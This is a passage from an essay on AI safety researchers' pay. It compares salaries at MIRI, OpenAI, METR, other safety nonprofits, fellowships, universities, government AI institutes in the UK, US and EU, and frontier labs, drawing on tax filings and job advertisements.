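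More than half of this pay was bonuses. Siviq, which publishes data from nonprofits' tax returns, lists a salary of $900,000 and a bonus of $1 million for Sutskever. Goodfellow received a salary of $208,243 and a bonus of $600,000, and Abbeel a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $250,000. Metz noted that the totals included signing bonuses, so they overstate what these men could expect in a normal year. Sutskever's pay fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018.

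OpenAI spent $7.1 million of its $11.2 million budget on its 52 employees. Sutskever and Goodfellow together received almost two-fifths of the $7.1 million. Only 16 people were paid more than $100,000, probably because many had joined partway through the year. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* concluded that anyone who wants top AI talent should set aside most of their budget for wages.

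MIRI's whole wage bill for 2016, including officers' pay, was about $945,000. OpenAI paid Sutskever alone twice that. Both were American nonprofits that said they wanted AI to turn out well for humanity, so neither charitable status nor a safety mission can explain the difference. Sutskever was one of the three Toronto researchers behind the 2012 result, and OpenAI had to persuade him to leave Google. MIRI didn't have to compete with a company like Google for most of its staff.

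The OpenAI figures don't show what safety researchers were paid. Goodfellow is the closest to a safety researcher on the list. He was famous for a method of generating realistic fake images, but he had also studied how small changes to an image can fool a neural network, which some people count as safety work. OpenAI listed "building a safety team" among its achievements that year, along with a toolkit for training AI agents, deep-learning infrastructure and several research papers, but the filing doesn't list the team's members or their pay.

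OpenAI had to list its five highest-paid ordinary employees, which implies an upper limit on the pay of any safety researcher not listed. The lowest-paid of the five in 2016 was Diederik Kingma, at $172,917, so unlisted safety researchers received no more than that in 2016, though someone who arrived in July could have had an annual salary of twice that. In 2017 the limit was $424,231. Unlisted safety researchers could therefore have had modest salaries or very good ones, well above anything MIRI was paying.

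The first person on the list with a clear background in safety is Dario Amodei, in 2018. He had led the safety team but was by then a research director, so his pay of $384,167 covered more than safety work. Kingma, who worked on generative models, earned within $1,000 of that, and John Schulman, who developed reinforcement learning methods, earned $541,667. In 2019, Chris Olah, who studied interpretability and is a much clearer example of a safety researcher, received about $420,000 from OpenAI and its related company, while Schulman received about $467,000. Two people are too few to establish a pay gap, but by 2019 at least one safety researcher was earning several times what Soares had earned two years earlier.

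Sutskever may have given up more money than anyone at MIRI, even though OpenAI paid him $1.9 million. He told Metz that he had turned down offers "for multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted at OpenAI, and that others had done the same. If the offers were only twice as large, he gave up $1.9 million in one year. Google and Facebook could also grant stock options, which OpenAI couldn't. Sutskever had an interest in presenting OpenAI as a place that people joined for its mission, and he didn't say how much of the other offers was in shares. But his claim is believable, because Google had employed him and several companies were short of people like him. He was a capabilities researcher, though, so he gave up the money to work at a nonprofit rather than to work on safety.

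Others soon went back to companies. Goodfellow returned to Google after 11 months, Abbeel left with two colleagues to found a robotics start-up, and Andrej Karpathy became head of AI at Tesla.

### Whether anything changed in 2018

Pay at MIRI caught up with pay for ordinary software jobs around 2018, as would be expected if safety researchers stopped sacrificing pay at about that time. Soares's pay rose from $70,000 in 2017 to $93,333 in 2018 and $128,290 in 2019, which took him past the median developer. In 2018 MIRI also listed ordinary employees above $100,000 for the first time in at least five years, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, who received $221,795.

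Pay for machine-learning specialists had risen much more in the meantime. Someone who joined MIRI in 2009 on $60,000 and could have earned $90,000 as a developer gave up $30,000 a year. Someone who joined in 2019 on $130,000 and could have earned $300,000, the bottom of Metz's range, gave up $170,000 a year. So 2018 is a reasonable date for the end of low pay for safety researchers at MIRI, but not for when safety researchers in general stopped giving up income. For those with deep-learning skills, the large sacrifices began in the 2010s.

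An increase in funding a year or two earlier also contributed to the rise at MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky then led, made its first multi-million-dollar AI grants in 2016 and 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI. It is among the largest donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, along with an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2017. MIRI's income rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017.

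At first MIRI spent the extra money mainly on more staff. Total wages for employees other than officers doubled from about $431,000 in 2015 to $865,000 in 2017, while Soares's salary hardly changed. Individuals got larger raises in 2018 and 2019. The new donors seem to have created safety jobs first and well-paid ones a little later, with their effect on salaries becoming visible in 2018. The cryptocurrency gift arrived at about the same time, so the raises can't be attributed to the grants alone.

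OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, which changed the form of pay more than the amount of cash. The new company could give staff equity, removing the main disadvantage of working there instead of at Google. Sutskever's cash pay was around $300,000 a year from 2020 to 2023, far below his 2016 total, probably because OpenAI now rewarded senior researchers with equity instead. A safety researcher at OpenAI could now share in the company's growth, which no safety researcher at MIRI could ever do. For people who could get hired by a lab, this was a bigger change than any in 2018.

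Most of the public evidence on pay also disappeared when most of OpenAI's staff moved from the nonprofit to its for-profit company. The nonprofit paid about $13 million in wages in 2018 and only $0.6 million in 2020, according to ProPublica. Its later tax forms cover only directors, officers and a handful of employees.

Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. This gave safety researchers another employer that paid in equity, and one that made safety central to its recruiting. There was no comparable change in nonprofit salaries that year. Soares earned almost exactly what he had in 2020, and Yudkowsky's pay rose by about a tenth. Anthropic's founding looks like a turning point mainly because of what its shares were later worth, which nobody weighing an offer in 2021 could have known.

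ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the possible explanation that best fits the very large salaries people quote today. Thomas Kwa's figure of $310,000 to $460,000 for a safety job at OpenAI is for a team the company set up in 2023. Yudkowsky's pay also tripled in 2023, to $573,477, but a surge in donations after ChatGPT can't be the reason, because MIRI's income that year was under $2 million and it was living off reserves. Investors' excitement about ChatGPT also raised what labs would pay for capabilities work. If those offers rose faster than safety salaries, a safety researcher hired in 2023 could be earning more than any predecessor and still be giving up more.

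## Pay at safety nonprofits since 2018

Most American safety nonprofits now pay experienced researchers more than the typical software developer earns. One of them, the AI evaluator METR, describes its cash salaries as competitive with those at frontier labs, though it cannot offer equity. Pay varies widely between organisations, and people who enter the field through a fellowship or a small grant earn far less.

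### Salaries on public forms

Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains new safety researchers. While MATS was reviewing its own salaries, he compiled the pay that many AI safety and effective altruist organisations had reported on Form 990 from 2019 to 2023 (Kidd, 2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*). The most common salary in the 2023 data was about $178,000. The salaries seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, with most values close together and a long tail of a few very high ones. The median of such a distribution is higher than its most common value, so the median salary was somewhat more than $178,000.

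The forms leave out many people who earned under $100,000. Kidd thought this made little difference to the medians, given the shape of the data. The limit of five ordinary staff per form is a bigger problem, because it also leaves out many people who earned more than $100,000.

MIRI's filing for 2024 suggests how large this bias is. The median salary among the 11 people with a listed salary was about $220,000. MIRI employed 28 people that year, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), and its total wage bill averages only about $154,000 per person. Part-year staff lower the second figure, so average full-time pay was probably between the two. Kidd's $178,000 is therefore better read as the pay of a fairly senior employee than of an ordinary one.

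The data also mix researchers with managers and grantmakers, so the figure isn't specifically a researcher's salary. Kidd left out OpenAI, which didn't seem to count as a safety nonprofit and whose best-paid staff work for its company. Kidd included the foundation Open Philanthropy, even though its best-paid people were probably on the payroll of a related company.

Kidd also found that organisations of similar size paid very different amounts for equivalent roles, and gave Redwood Research and FAR.AI, both in Berkeley, as an example. Kidd guessed that this was mainly because some had more funding, and that inconsistent pay policies might also contribute.

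Kidd considered MATS's own salaries fair and reasonably competitive. In 2023 its two co-directors earned $143,000 and $155,000, according to Lucido Data's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on a filing by the charity that employed them at the time. Both salaries were below the most common one in Kidd's data. Two machine-learning engineers at the same charity earned $151,000 and $182,000.

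Filings for 2024 show a similar spread. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco paid three research engineers $144,000, $153,000 and $192,000, according to Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. These salaries are within the $140,000 to $200,000 range it has advertised for the job. Its executive director's pay rose 45% in a year, from $221,000 to $321,000. EleutherAI, which builds open language models and studies how models work, paid less. Lucido Data's *The EleutherAI Institute* lists $165,000 for its lead researcher, $111,000 for a senior researcher and $104,000 for a researcher. The last two earned less than the median American software developer, who made about $133,000 that year.

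### Six years of pay at MIRI

MIRI's filings are the most useful for tracking individuals' pay because several people appear in them year after year. The table gives the salaries ProPublica reproduces for Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the highest-paid other person on each filing.

| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Best-paid other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $147,697 | $128,290 | Edward Kmett, $428,513 |
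| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | Edward Kmett, $399,839 |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | Edward Kmett, $599,902 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | Scott Worley, $277,830 |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | Benya Fallenstein, $239,954 |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | Scott Garrabrant, $296,735 |

Yudkowsky's salary of $600,000 caused an argument on the EA Forum in 2026, but MIRI had paid Kmett, a programmer, almost exactly as much in 2021. For three years Kmett earned more than twice as much as either of MIRI's best-known researchers. MIRI was evidently willing to pay some people close to industry rates while its leaders earned much less.

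Most other researchers on the forms earned between $140,000 and $250,000. Fallenstein's pay rose from $144,000 in 2019 to about $240,000 in 2023. Evan Hubinger, who studied how a trained model might develop its own goals, earned just under $150,000 each year from 2020 to 2022. Prices rose by about 13% over that time, so Hubinger's pay fell in real terms while demand for AI researchers was growing.

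The 2024 form also lists $222,834 in "other" compensation for Garrabrant and $132,111 for Abram Demski, whose salary was $169,915. This column normally covers benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions, and for most of their colleagues it was between $9,000 and $29,000. The two large sums look like one-off payments, so they are a poor guide to either researcher's pay in a normal year.

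### METR's advertised ranges

METR tests how much frontier models can do without human help and how dangerous that makes them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. It has advertised jobs often enough to show how the pay it offers has changed, although the jobs have changed too.

In 2024, METR sought a research scientist to design experiments that would check its tests of dangerous capabilities. Around the same time, it advertised for a research engineer who would focus more on building and running those tests. It also sought a manager to recruit and lead a team. By April 2025, METR had a technical team of about 12 and was looking for people to study whether AI systems could do AI research.

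In December 2025, METR advertised for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* to lead projects on measuring AI progress, and offered $21,000 to anyone who referred the person it hired. In March 2026, it merged its separate research vacancies into one, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. By June, it was hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, which relied more on software engineering than on research science (METR, 2026). It was still recruiting for that team in August, when it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

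| Online by | Job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–365,000 |
| May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–420,000 |
| May 2024 | Manager, evaluations team | $209,000–555,000 |
| April 2025 | Research engineer or scientist | $158,000–276,000 |
| December 2025 | (Senior) research engineer or scientist | $250,000–450,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–450,000 |
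| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 |
| August 2026 | Member of technical staff, evaluations | $286,000–503,000 |

METR's minimum advertised salary for researchers rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2026, and its maximum by almost 40%. Some of this must be because METR was looking for more experienced people. The maximum for a manager in 2024 was higher than any salary METR listed for researchers in 2026, and the maximum for researchers fell in 2025 before it rose. But the salary range for the merged research job rose by 14% at the bottom and 12% at the top between consecutive advertisements in March and June 2026, which looks more like an actual pay rise.

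Few people seem to have earned near the maximum in 2024. METR's filing for that year, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists six people with technical job titles. They earned between $144,693 and $268,462, including pay that two of them received from a related organisation, probably the Alignment Research Center, which METR had recently left. Only one of the six earned more than the middle of the range for research scientists, though some may have joined partway through the year. Barnes, who ran METR, received $248,374. Everyone listed earned less than the minimum METR offered new researchers two years later.

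METR has also changed the employers it compares its pay with. An older notice, still in its job feed in 2026, described pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, excluding equity. By November 2026, METR's *Careers* promised "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs". METR also matches pension contributions up to 8% of salary, or about $23,000 a year for someone on the minimum salary. It would consider salaries "much higher" than the stated maximum for very experienced researchers.

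Other safety nonprofits offer much less. FAR.AI, which works on deception, security and interpretability, has advertised for research scientists at $120,000 to $190,000. The top of that range is almost $100,000 below METR's 2026 minimum. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and adjusts pay for location, which may explain some of the gap, but it also recruits in Berkeley, where METR has its office. The salaries of two researchers at safety nonprofits in the same city could therefore differ by a factor of two or more.

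### Fellowships and grants

Many people start in safety research on a stipend. Redwood Research, for example, directs people looking for a fellowship to MATS or to Astra, a programme run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation. In 2026 MATS paid fellows about $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and a computing budget. Astra paid about $8,400 a month for up to six months.

MATS's stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, the same figure that a participant in Parra's thread gave for a marginal safety researcher. Astra's is equivalent to about $100,000 a year. A METR researcher on the 2026 minimum salary earns as much in three weeks as MATS pays for the whole programme. Anthropic's safety fellowship paid $3,850 a week in 2026, about three times as much as MATS. MATS also provides free housing in Berkeley, which narrows that gap but doesn't close it.

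Fellows are not normally employees, so they usually get no health insurance or pension contributions. They also have no guarantee of a job afterwards. MATS can extend its support by six months or more, but someone who spends three months as a fellow and then three months looking for work lives on $15,000 for half a year.

Independent researchers apply to a funder such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, for living expenses while they work on a project. These grants are typically tens of thousands of dollars and last from a few months to a year. An American living on one may owe self-employment tax at 15.3%, twice the rate an employee pays, and has to buy health insurance. A $90,000 grant is therefore worth noticeably less than a $90,000 salary, even if the researcher has no gap between grants.

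Safety work most clearly pays badly for people on fellowships, though they may not lose much income by taking one. Someone who leaves a software job for a fellowship gives up a good income, but a student who would otherwise have worked as a teaching assistant that summer may earn more.

### Where the money comes from

Donations made up 99.7% of METR's income in 2024. The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has granted $36 million to Redwood, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Its grants to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, grew from $8.5 million in April 2025 to $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch's *Funders*.

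MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic.

Staff at frontier labs are another source of funding, though not for every nonprofit. METR used to accept donations from individual lab employees within limits, but its *Why donate?* states that it now refuses them. This excludes some of the people who are most likely to value its work and are able to fund it.

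Donors clearly limit what a nonprofit can pay, since it can't safely promise a $300,000 salary on a grant that runs out in a year. Kidd goes further and suggests that differences in funding explain differences in pay, but the evidence for this is mixed. MIRI took in $25.6 million in 2021, over three times its income the year before, yet Soares's salary stayed the same. His salary rose by 82% over the next three years, when MIRI took in less than $2 million a year and spent between $5 million and $7 million a year. MIRI (2024) explained that large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go without a formal fundraiser since 2019. Those gifts made the later raises affordable but don't explain their timing.

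The timing at METR was similar. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that backs large charitable projects (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). This was roughly twice what METR spent that year. In spring 2025, it was still advertising research jobs at $158,000 to $276,000. The higher ranges appeared by the end of 2025, after labs had sharply raised their offers.

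FAR.AI's salaries are the hardest to explain by funding. It received $24.3 million in 2024 and spent $8.6 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, while METR received $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million. Yet FAR.AI later offered much lower salaries than METR. Part of its income may have been grants meant to last several years, and it may have preferred to hire more people at lower pay, but money alone doesn't account for the gap. Funding seems more likely to set an upper limit on salaries, which a nonprofit approaches when it has to compete with labs for the same people. METR competes with labs more than most nonprofits do, because it needs staff who can judge what labs tell it about their newest models.

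The upper limit on pay may soon rise. Stan reported in September 2026 that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected that new AI fortunes would add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Only a small part of this money would go to AI safety. These donations would also make salaries at safety nonprofits depend partly on the labs' share prices, so even researchers who own no shares could lose their jobs if those prices collapsed.

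### Unfilled jobs at up to $503,000

In the summer of 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a lack of talent rather than money. Business Standard repeated the remarks and added that METR had about 35 employees and was offering up to $503,000. Barnes wanted the organisation to be several times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview published on August 3.

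In an earlier appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes had written that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, especially because of "the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". By August METR had raised its salaries and found donors to pay for them, but it still had vacancies. It later secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. If wages were its only expense, that would pay 35 people $503,000 each for four years.

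Safety researchers may still give something up by working at a nonprofit, even though salaries of up to $503,000 have failed to attract enough of them. METR's 2024 filing suggests that most new staff start well below the top of the range. The vacancies also have at least three possible causes, which have different implications for pay.

First, very few people can do the work. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the whole field was short of people and that a tenfold increase would be welcome. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports the same worry among people who want the law to require outside audits of AI companies. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent risk evaluations about every four months, and too few people are qualified to do them. If people are this scarce, higher pay at METR would mostly draw staff from other safety teams, at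 least until more people had trained. Those who can do the work would also have excellent alternatives.

Competition from labs is another likely cause. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* quotes a technology executive who puts AI safety researchers among the three groups that large companies recruit most aggressively. A recruiter in the same article estimates that AI salaries rose by 35–45% in two years. METR's maximum for researchers rose about as much between 2024 and 2026, so it may only have kept pace with the market. Chris Painter, METR's president, said its salaries are close to those at companies but that it offers no stock. If candidates turn METR down because labs offer more, those who accept $503,000 are giving up money.

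Strict hiring standards could also leave jobs empty. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that organisations were turning away promising junior applicants because they had too few senior researchers to supervise them. The organisations preferred people who could work independently from the start, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. METR uses work tests and usually a trial of about two days. An organisation with strict standards can have hundreds of applicants and still report a shortage. A rejected applicant may have no better offer in AI, in which case taking the job would not have meant giving one up.

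METR could help separate these causes by publishing how many candidates decline its offers and where they go instead. Without those figures, Painter's remark about stock is the best evidence that competing offers matter for experienced staff, and the MATS interviews suggest that a lack of supervision matters more for beginners. This would also explain why one research job in the field is advertised at $503,000 while another pays $15,000 for three months.

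## Pay in universities and government institutes

Universities and government institutes pay both safety and capabilities researchers much less than frontier labs do. A safety researcher who joins one usually gives up income, and a capabilities researcher probably does too.

The sector gap is the difference between what a public employer and a company would pay the same person. The safety gap is the difference between what a single employer pays for safety research and for equally skilled capabilities research. Suppose two professors in one department each earn $200,000. One studies interpretability and the other studies training methods, and a lab would pay either of them $600,000. The sector gap is $400,000 a year for both, and the safety gap is zero. If the lab would instead pay the professor who studies training methods $800,000, the interpretability professor would give up less by staying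 at the university.

### Stipends and salaries at universities

Doctoral students earn the least. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, raised its minimum stipend, which is free of income tax, to £21,805 a year from October 2026, or £23,805 in London, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026). UKRI now aims to keep the stipend at or above the take-home pay of someone on the national living wage, the legal minimum for most adult workers. Even after large increases, students on the minimum stipend in January 2026 were only 6% better off in real terms than those five years earlier. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship pays $37,000 a year, and some universities pay more.

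Pay rises after the doctorate but stays far below company levels. In July 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a fixed-term research post in London at £54,612 to £58,482. Postdoctoral researchers at American universities commonly earn $60,000 to $80,000. A new assistant professor of computer science at a large American university typically earns somewhat over $100,000 for a nine-month year, and an established full professor around $200,000. Many earn additional summer pay from research grants.

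None of these figures is evidence of a pay gap between safety and capabilities researchers. UKRI's minimum stipend is the same for a student who looks for deception in language models as for one who makes them train faster. Postdoctoral pay mostly follows a scale based on grade and experience, which leaves little room to pay more for one topic.

A pay gap between safety and capabilities researchers is more likely among professors, who negotiate individually. A department may raise a professor's salary to match a company's offer, so if capabilities researchers get more or better offers, they could earn more than safety researchers of the same rank. The University of California publishes individual employees' pay, so someone could test this at Berkeley by comparing professors of similar seniority and reputation. But Berkeley has only a handful of safety professors, so one unusually famous person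 in either group could determine the result.

### What academics get besides salary

Professors can often narrow the pay gap with industry without leaving their jobs. American universities commonly let them spend about a day a week on consulting, and many allow a year or two of leave to work at a company. Pieter Abbeel kept his professorship at Berkeley while he worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton combined a post at the University of Toronto with part-time work at Google for a decade.

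Abbeel and Hinton were both capabilities researchers at the time, but safety researchers now have similar outside opportunities. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and has studied how to break the safeguards of language models, co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, served as research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, though a post like that adds influence more than money. If companies pay more for advice on training than for advice on safety, a capabilities professor could earn more in total than a safety professor with the same university salary.

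Tenure protects professors from dismissal in most circumstances, which is valuable in a field where companies reorganise their research teams at short notice. Academics can also choose their own questions and publish the answers, including ones that embarrass a lab. These benefits help make up for low salaries, but mainly for professors. Doctoral students, who have the lowest salaries, can also publish, but they have no tenure and little to offer as consultants.

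### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pays its technical staff far more than ordinary civil servants. Each researcher receives a normal civil-service base salary plus a "technical allowance". According to AISI's careers page, the allowance is part of regular pay and staff can spend it as they like. The table shows the rates in *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 AISI advertisement for researchers who try to defeat the safeguards on AI models.

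| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), advertised a job as *Telecoms Economic Security Policy Adviser* at £61,620 to £68,570 in August 2026. The bottom of that range is the same as the base salary at AISI's Level 5, but with the allowance the AISI researcher earns at least £43,000 more. Researchers at AISI's two most senior levels also earn more than many senior civil servants. Pay Band 1 of the Senior Civil Service, which mostly covers deputy directors, runs from £86,000 to £117,800, according to the UK Government's *SCS Pay 2026-27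 Practitioner Guide* (2026).

The government seems to pay extra for scarce technical skill rather than for safety work itself. According to AISI's advertisement, the job is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff because it requires deep expertise in both AI safety and advanced AI systems. Someone who writes AI safety policy without that expertise would probably earn about as much as the telecoms adviser.

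Labs in London pay much more than AISI. A mid-2026 London advertisement for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offered £260,000 to £370,000. This is also safety work, so the gap between that range and AISI's £145,000 is entirely due to sector. Someone able to train models instead could earn up to £630,000, the maximum in Anthropic's London advertisement for *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*. Anthropic's staff also get equity.

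AISI pays 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, into a pension. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600, which brings the package to roughly £167,000, still £93,000 below the lowest pay Anthropic offered an alignment researcher.

The gap may be growing. An earlier version of the alignment job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, offered £250,000 to £270,000 in January 2026. The maximum rose by £100,000 within a few months, although Anthropic may have opened the job to more senior people. AISI's Level 3 package was the same in 2026 as in a 2025 advertisement, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, that offered £65,000 to £75,000. AISI raised the base salary by £4,130 and cut the allowance by the same amount, so a new junior researcher in 2026 got a slightly larger pension contribution and no other increase.

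It is less clear how many AISI researchers could have had a lab job. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report that gives no number. The claim is plausible for senior staff, since the institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but less so for someone who joins at Level 3. Some staff described their time there as a "tour of duty", and a short stay limits how much pay they give up. Two years at £145,000 instead of £315,000, the middle of Anthropic's alignment range, means giving up £340,000 in salary, plus whatever the equity would have been worth.

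### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025 it advertised for a research scientist in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. When it advertised again in February, the range was $121,785 to $197,200 (NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026)).

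These are ordinary federal salaries. The minimum is the starting salary in Washington for grade 13 of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale for white-collar staff, and the maximum is the ceiling for the whole scale. NIST recruited for the post under a special procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, which speeds up hiring but doesn't raise the salary.

CAISI's maximum salary is almost the same as AISI's, which is worth about $195,000, but CAISI recruits in a more expensive market. In the San Francisco Bay Area, even the nonprofit METR's minimum salary for similar work is almost $90,000 higher than CAISI's maximum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He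 wanted more funding so that CAISI could recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

CAISI received $10 million in 2026, enough to pay about 50 people the maximum salary if it had no other expenses. The House member sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year. A larger budget would let it hire more people, but the federal pay ceiling would still apply unless the government used one of its exceptions for critical posts.

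Job security and open research, which might lead someone to accept a lower government salary, have also weakened in Washington. NIST's advertisement said that the new scientist would write research publications and publicise the findings. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two months earlier, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. By November the centre had been renamed, had lost several staff and had no permanent leader (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026)).

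### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has the most rigid pay of the three. In July 2026 it invited applications for about 40 posts in 2027, according to the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Some are for specialists in model evaluation, interpretability and alignment. The contracts last one year, and the Commission can extend them to a total of six years.

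Degree-level contract staff across the EU institutions share one pay scale, based mostly on experience. An interpretability researcher at the AI Office therefore gets the same basic pay as an equally experienced specialist in money laundering. In examples from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, staff with under five years' experience start on €4,449 a month (about €53,400 a year) and keep €3,856 a month after deductions. Those with at least 17 years' experience started on about €75,000 a year in 2025, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). The top of the scale is about €112,000 a year (EU Employment's *Contract Agents FG IV salary*).

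The European Commission (2025) also sought temporary staff for the AI Office on the better-paid scale for permanent officials, at grades 5 to 12. Grade 12 starts at €14,604 a month, or about €175,000 a year, under the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025). That is roughly what AISI pays at Level 7, and EU staff pay less tax, but few recruits are likely to start that high. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent advertisements in autumn 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000.

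Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but couldn't compete with pay for AI expertise. The AI Office can also hire only EU citizens, and some applicants took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. Brussels isn't a major centre of AI research, so better-paid jobs are usually in London, Paris or the United States. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, which suggests that governments compete for these researchers with each other as well as with labs.

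### Safety careers in China

In China, the main difficulty is finding a safety job. An October 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes ambitious graduates in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but were expected to get a "real" job eventually. Apart from underfunded PhDs and a few other posts, they had no established career path. The article contrasts this with San Francisco, Washington and London, where worrying about AI can be "a very-well-paid career".

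The government salaries in Washington and London fit ChinaTalk's description only when compared with ordinary pay. AISI's lowest offer is well above typical full-time pay in London, but its highest is a little over half the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers. ChinaTalk's comparison is between having these careers and having none, and its description is correct on those terms.

ChinaTalk blames a lack of money more than a lack of concern. China has 539 billionaires, but its charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave most of the Chinese donations, largely to health and education. A 2016 law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership, and another law requires foreign nonprofits to register or work through an approved Chinese partner. A donor like Coefficient Giving would struggle to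 fund independent safety research in China.

Most of the remaining work is done at state-backed institutes that have other priorities. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also builds its own language models. China's counterpart to AISI is a network of people who already work at universities and other institutes, and it has no staff or budget of its own.

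The article gives no Chinese salaries, so it doesn't show whether Shanghai AI Lab pays its safety researchers less than the people who train its models. If the lab pays both groups the same, its few safety researchers lose no pay by choosing safety. But graduates who can't get one of those posts have to do safety research unpaid or work on something else, and a comparison of salaries within the lab would leave them out.

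## Safety and capabilities salaries inside the same company

OpenAI and Anthropic offer typical safety and capabilities researchers about the same base salary. Their highest advertised salaries are more often for capabilities work, and the very large offers Meta made to rival labs' staff in 2025 seem to have gone mostly to people who train models. A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic probably gives up little or no salary by working on safety, unless they could have been among the best-paid capabilities researchers in the industry.

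Job advertisements are the best evidence here. A fair comparison needs two jobs at the same company, in the same city and for people with similar experience. The month also matters, because both labs changed their salary ranges during 2026. The salaries below are base pay for jobs in San Francisco, a few of which were also open to people elsewhere. Each date is a month when the advertisement was online.

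### Advertised salaries at OpenAI

The closest match is between two OpenAI jobs on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. The *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* automates the company's own research. The *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* tries to stop such systems from escaping human control. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for the safety job in June 2026 and the same range for the capabilities job in August.

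By October, OpenAI had raised the salary range for the safety job to $380,000–$500,000. If the range for the capabilities job had not changed since August, the midpoint for the safety job was now $70,000 higher. But OpenAI may well have raised the capabilities range too.

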